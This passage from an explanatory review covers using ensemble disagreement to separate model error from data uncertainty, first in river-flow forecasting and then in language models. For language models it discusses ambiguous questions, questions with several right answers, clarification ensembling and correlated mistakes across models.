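A weak benchmark can also make a hydrological theory look better than it is. Kratzert and colleagues criticize papers that train a large network on very little data and then report that some adaptation improves it, because an improperly trained network is trivial to beat. Even their own networks probably leave some information unused, since accuracy was still rising at 531 catchments. Beven's objection also applies, because part of a network's advantage may come from learning consistent faults in the data. A network that captures most of the information on ordinary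 days may still be a poor benchmark for floods near the highest flow it can predict.

### Does the remaining disagreement point to bad inputs?

If training on many rivers removes most of the model error, the disagreement that remains may come mostly from bad inputs. Suppose an ensemble trained on one river disagrees strongly on 20 days in a decade. On 15 of those days, a real storm exceeded anything in the local record, and on the other five, the gauge jammed and gave false readings. Only a quarter of the disagreements indicate a bad input. After training on hundreds of rivers, the members no longer disagree strongly about 13 of the storms, because the training data include similar ones from elsewhere. If they still disagree about the other two storms and the five false readings, five of the seven disagreements now indicate a bad input.

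This works only if the ensemble members have seen many similar storms but few similar faults. But a large collection of records also contains many faulty readings. If gauges often jam in the same way, the members can learn what usually happens on such days and all predict a suitably wide distribution. Their disagreement then disappears along with the model error. A gauge that records 20 mm when 40 mm fell was never among the 20 warnings, because 20 mm is an ordinary reading.

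For disagreement to reveal a bad input, the members also have to respond to it differently, and broad training makes their responses more alike. In the straight-line example, the slopes of members trained on one river have a standard deviation of 0.04, compared with 0.002 for members trained on 100 rivers. If the gauge reads 20 mm too high, every prediction in both ensembles shifts by about 8 mm. The differences in slope contribute a standard deviation of 0.8 mm to the disagreement in the first ensemble, but only 0.04 mm in the second. Broad training therefore reduces the disagreement caused by the bad input along with disagreement from other sources.

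Finally, the remaining model error has to be small or shared by all the members, because otherwise it causes disagreement too. Members trained from different random starts can still make different predictions where even 531 catchments provide few examples, such as glacier-fed rivers in a heat wave. Disagreement there reflects a gap in the training data, and the inputs may be accurate.

None of these studies tests the claim directly. Klotz and colleagues suggest applying dropout to CMAL when a forecaster mistrusts an input, to see how much the predicted distribution changes. They illustrate this with 25 dropout samples at three points in one flow record, but not with inputs known to be faulty. A reviewer of the conformal prediction study asked how its error bars respond when only the rainfall increases. Auer and colleagues agreed that this would be interesting but left it to future work. *Unveiling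 the limits* comes closer because it changed the rainfall given to an ensemble, but the new values represented real storms, not faulty readings. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* (2026) makes small, targeted changes to the weather inputs to help water managers choose reliable models, not to find faulty readings.

A researcher could test this directly by training ensembles on 1, 10, 100 and 531 catchments and then corrupting some of the test inputs, for example by halving the rain in some storms and shifting it by a day in others. She would check whether disagreement identifies the corrupted days, and whether it does so better as the number of catchments grows. Each corrupted day would need to be compared with an uncorrupted day that has similar recorded weather. Otherwise, an ensemble whose members just disagree more about heavy rain could appear to detect faulty gauges.

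## Does disagreement among language models reveal an ambiguous question?

A question can leave out information needed to answer it, just as a rainfall record leaves out the temperatures a river model needs to account for snow. "When did The Office end?" doesn't specify which series the user means. The British series ended in 2003 and the American one in 2013. A language model, a network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, may have learned both dates and still have no way to tell which one the user wants. More training won't supply the missing detail, but the user can add it in another sentence.

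Suppose a user puts this question to five models. If each model answers 2003 half the time and 2013 half the time, the five agree perfectly even though the question is unclear, and the entropy split correctly assigns the whole bit of uncertainty to the data part. But if three models always answer 2013 and two always answer 2003, the split assigns nearly a whole bit to the model part. All five may have learned both dates and may differ only because some saw more American text in training.

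| Question and answers | Data part | Model part | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous; every model gives both dates equally often | 1.00 bit | 0 | The question |
| Ambiguous; three models always give 2013, two always give 2003 | 0 | 0.97 bit | The question |
| Ambiguous; all five models always give 2013 | 0 | 0 | The question |
| Clear; three models always give one date, two always give another | 0 | 0.97 bit | At least two of the models |

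An ambiguous question can produce the same disagreement among models as a clear question that some of them get wrong, or it can produce no disagreement.

### Asking again, asking other models and rewording

A user with only one model can ask it the same question many times. Language models usually pick each word at random according to the probabilities they calculate, so the answers can vary. Researchers group the answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", and calculate the entropy over the groups, which they call semantic entropy. This measures the spread of one model's predictions, so a user who wants to measure disagreement between models has to ask several.

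Rewording a question changes the input rather than the model. "In which year did The Office finish?" is as ambiguous as "When did The Office end?", since both could refer to the British or the American series. If the answer changes between them, the model is sensitive to phrasing. "When did the British series The Office end?" specifies the series, so a different answer there suggests that the original question had more than one reading.

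Comparing a model's repeated answers is a poor way to detect ambiguity. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models can settle on an arbitrary reading and answer consistently. Their uncertainty scores were lower for ambiguous questions than for questions they answered incorrectly, and they almost never asked for clarification. As with the gauge that reads 20 mm when 40 mm fell, nothing about the model's behaviour looks unusual. Some models did better when they had to state their uncertainty in words.

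### Input clarification ensembling

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, proposed keeping the model fixed and varying the meaning of the question. A language model first writes several clarified versions of the question, or leaves it alone if it is already clear. The answering model then answers each version several times. If $p^{(k)}$ is the distribution of answers to version $k$, and $\bar p$ is the average over all $K$ versions, the split is

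$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I}_{\text{input part}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H\big(p^{(k)}\big)}_{\text{model part}}.$$

This is the same formula as for an ensemble of models, but the two terms have swapped meanings. Disagreement between versions indicates a problem with the question, and the uncertainty remaining within each version indicates a gap in the model's knowledge.

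Suppose a model always answers 2013 for the American series, but for the British one it answers 2003 half the time and 2004 half the time. Across both versions, 2013 has a probability of 50 percent and the other two dates have 25 percent each, so the total entropy is 1.5 bits. The average entropy within a version is 0.5 bit, and the remaining 1 bit comes from the ambiguous question. The user could remove that bit by naming the country, and better knowledge of British television would remove the other half bit.

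Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining uncertainty measures the model's ignorance only if all data uncertainty comes from ambiguity. A clear question about the next toss of a fair coin would leave 1 bit of uncertainty within every version of it, and the method would count that bit as the model's ignorance.

They tested whether they could use the input part to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. They had gpt-3.5-turbo answer 200 questions from AmbigQA, a collection that people had labelled for ambiguity. They also built AmbigInst, a set of tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous case scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing scores 50 percent.

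| Method | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of repeated answers | 54.9% | 66.0% |
| Asking the model how sure it is that the input is ambiguous | 55.0% | 57.9% |
| Data part of an ensemble with different worked examples | 53.6% | – |
| Input part, with clarifications written by a language model | 71.7% | 81.3% |
| Input part, with the dataset's own clarifications | 89.8% | 96.7% |

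The ensemble in the third row was a low-compute substitute for a deep ensemble. Every member was the same model, with a different set of worked examples in its prompt. The ensemble's data part should have been larger for ambiguous questions, but it averaged 0.13 for both ambiguous and clear questions. Changing the examples is a much smaller change than training a new model, so this result doesn't show that a real deep ensemble would also fail.

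The last two rows show how much the scores depend on good clarifications. AmbigQA's ambiguities are often subtle, and some become apparent only after reading Wikipedia, so the model that writes the clarifications misses many of them. The scores with the dataset's own clarifications are probably too high to aim for, though, because a list of several valid readings already shows that the question is ambiguous.

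### When ignorance looks like clarity

The answers to clarified questions still depend on what the answering model has learned. If a model has learned only the American date and answers 2013 for both series, the input part is zero, and the question looks clear only because the model lacks the other date. Conversely, if a model gives different dates for "the American version" and "the US remake", which mean the same thing, the method counts the difference as ambiguity.

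Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, call both effects epistemic leakage. To test for it, they kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered them. If the input part depended only on the question, this change would make no difference. On AmbigQA, smaller models were up to 4.2 percentage points worse at identifying ambiguous questions than larger models from the same family. The pattern was weaker on two other benchmarks and in one case reversed. In a crossed design of models and clarifications, the input part's dependence on the answering model would appear as an interaction.

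One proposed method leaves out the answers. It groups clarifications of the question by meaning, optionally estimates how likely each meaning is, and calculates the entropy over the meanings. Across three benchmarks, its average AUROC was 63.3 percent, compared with 60.9 percent for clarification ensembling. The gain was largest for questions that a model had to turn into database queries. Many correct queries can express the same meaning, so answers can differ even when the question is clear.

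An AUROC of 63 percent still means rating a clear question as more ambiguous than an ambiguous one more than a third of the time. Newer models don't seem to have made the task much easier. On AmbigQA, clarification ensembling scored 72 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 64 percent with both GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.2 90B. Hou and colleagues had achieved about 72 percent with much older models, although the set-ups differed. Leaving out the answers also doesn't stop the method from depending on what the model knows, as Nahum and colleagues accept. A model that has never encountered the British series won't list it as a possible meaning.

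Another option is to have a second model read the repeated answers and judge whether they vary because the question is unclear or because the first model lacks knowledge. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tested such judgements by adding clarifications to the questions. Uncertainty fell sharply for questions that the second model had labelled ambiguous, but hardly changed for those where it had identified missing knowledge. This is good evidence for the judgements because the clarifications reduced the ambiguity without supplying the missing knowledge.

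*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that uncertainty scores predicted wrong answers better when combined with an ambiguity signal, for every model and dataset tested. The approach needs training questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear.

### Questions with several right answers

Some questions have several right answers no matter how carefully they are worded. For example, "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" has three: heat, fuel and oxygen. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) studied whether uncertainty measures still work for such questions.

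They first explain why disagreement indicates model error when a question has only one right answer. If three models give three different answers, at least two of them must be wrong, so strong disagreement guarantees a large model error. Agreement does not guarantee a small error, but if the models are usually right, confident shared mistakes must be fairly rare.

Neither argument holds when several answers are right. If one model always answers "heat", another "fuel" and the third "oxygen", they disagree as much as possible over three answers, yet all three are correct. If the right distribution is one third for each answer, the average of their predictions matches it exactly. Tomov and colleagues also prove that no formula applied to a single predicted distribution can separate model error from data uncertainty. A prediction of one third for each answer may be perfect, or it may come from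 a model that is guessing at a question with one right answer.

To test this, they needed to know how often each answer should occur. They counted how often each answer appears in English Wikipedia alongside the question's key words, and used another model to check that the passages stated the fact. For the fire triangle, they found 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, so the target probabilities are 35, 36 and 29 percent. They did this for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and named the new versions MAQA* and AmbigQA*. Model error is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target distribution and the model's.

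The table shows how often each measure correctly ranked two questions by model error, where 0.5 is chance. The ensemble combined Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The ranges cover different models or model versions.

| Measure | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Semantic entropy of repeated answers | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |

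Disagreement went from a good measure of model error to one no better than chance on MAQA* and only slightly better than chance on AmbigQA*. On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, several measures tended to give higher scores where model error was lower. An earlier study, *MAQA* (2024), also found that uncertainty measures lost more accuracy on questions with several right answers than on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, and suggests that most ambiguous questions still call for a single answer.

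However, "model error" in these tests means divergence from a distribution based on Wikipedia's counts. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", those counts give Elsa 67 percent and Anna 33 percent. A model that answers Elsa 98 percent of the time and Anna otherwise is always right, but its divergence is about 0.66 nat. If a question had only one right answer, a model would get the same score by giving that answer just 52 percent of the time. The tests therefore show that disagreement doesn't measure distance from the Wikipedia distribution, but that distance matters less to someone who just wants one correct answer.

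Tomov and colleagues checked their counts against other collections of text and found similar distributions. But they concede that nobody has shown language models would approach these frequencies with unlimited training data.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Companies train language models on much of the same text, so the models may share mistakes as well as knowledge. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

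Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. An ensemble of the best available models may therefore make especially similar mistakes.

This problem seems to persist in more recent work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right 75 percent of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority would be right on about 98 percent of questions.

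Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, accurate models will all give the right answer and be marked wrong, so they will appear to share a mistake. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, the key is wrong for 20 of them, and two models make independent mistakes. If each model really answers 60 percent of the questions correctly, they give the same answer on about 35 percent of the questions that both appear to get wrong. If each really answers 95 percent correctly, this rises to 87 percent, because the key is wrong for most of those questions.

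Errors in the answer key could therefore explain part of the link between accuracy and shared mistakes. They can't easily explain why models from the same company agree more, because Kim and colleagues found this after accounting for accuracy. An ambiguous question can have a similar effect if the key reflects one reading and most models choose the other.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 of its models got the same 160 questions wrong in a test of more than 12,000. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option. If the models had guessed among the nine wrong options, typically about 23 percent of them would have chosen the most popular one. The models may share a misconception, but someone should also check the answer key for those seven questions. If the key is wrong, the models' agreement will have revealed a data error that a search for disagreement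 would have missed.

### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between models can be useful even when they share many mistakes. Suppose two models answer 100 clear questions. Both are right on 72, each is right alone on 8, and both are wrong on 12. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those 12, as in Kim and colleagues' data, they agree on about 79 questions and disagree on 21. The first model is wrong on 9 percent of the questions where they agree and 62 percent of those where they disagree, so disagreement is a strong sign of error here. But if the models' mistakes were independent, the first would be wrong on only 2 percent of the questions where they agreed, so shared mistakes make agreement much weaker evidence that an answer is right.

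Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this kind of warning on answers that a model repeats consistently. They score the similarity of two answers from 0 to 1. If $\bar s_{\text{own}}$ is the average similarity among one model's own answers, and $\bar s_{\text{others}}$ is their average similarity to other models' answers, then

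$$\underbrace{1-\bar s_{\text{others}}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{(1-\bar s_{\text{own}})}_{\text{data part}} + \underbrace{(\bar s_{\text{own}}-\bar s_{\text{others}})}_{\text{model part}}.$$

The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, Granite 3.0 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on ten tasks, including trivia, mathematics, translation and summarizing. Among the 5 percent of answers with the smallest data part, wrong answers had a significantly larger model part than right ones. The sum of the two parts also identified wrong answers better than the data part alone when both measures used ten answers per question. They report similar benefits for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on factual questions.

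The names of the two parts are misleading, though. A model that guesses a date it never learned will give inconsistent answers, and the data part will include this ignorance. If one model always answers 2013 for The Office and half of the others' answers are 2003, the model part is 0.5, even though the disagreement arises because the question is ambiguous. Hamidieh and colleagues found the model part most informative for tasks with a single correct answer, which fits Tomov and colleagues' results.

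*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures disagreement by the probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer, so the second model doesn't have to produce its own. The paper treats a very improbable answer as a likely error, but it also suggests using the same signal to find "hard or ambiguous examples" for training. The signal can therefore show that a question deserves attention, but someone still has to work out whether the question is ambiguous or the first model is wrong.

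Hamidieh and colleagues ran their main tests on models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026. Their results may not carry over to stronger models, because if those models share more of their mistakes, disagreement between them may reveal a smaller proportion of errors.

### Why larger models may disagree less

Members of an ensemble may also disagree less because they are larger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a large network may behave like an average of many smaller ones inside it. Suppose the predictions of small networks vary independently with a variance of 1. The average of ten such networks has a variance of 0.1, so two of these averages will disagree much less than two small networks would, but they will still make any mistake that all the small networks share.

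Kirsch found that disagreement shrank in this way when he built ensembles out of ensembles, and that a similar effect occurred in wider networks, from simple ones to advanced image classifiers. These experiments don't establish that the same happens in language models, which also differ from one another in their data and training methods. Kirsch recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting large networks into varied sub-models, but this requires access to a network's internals, which users of commercial language models rarely have.
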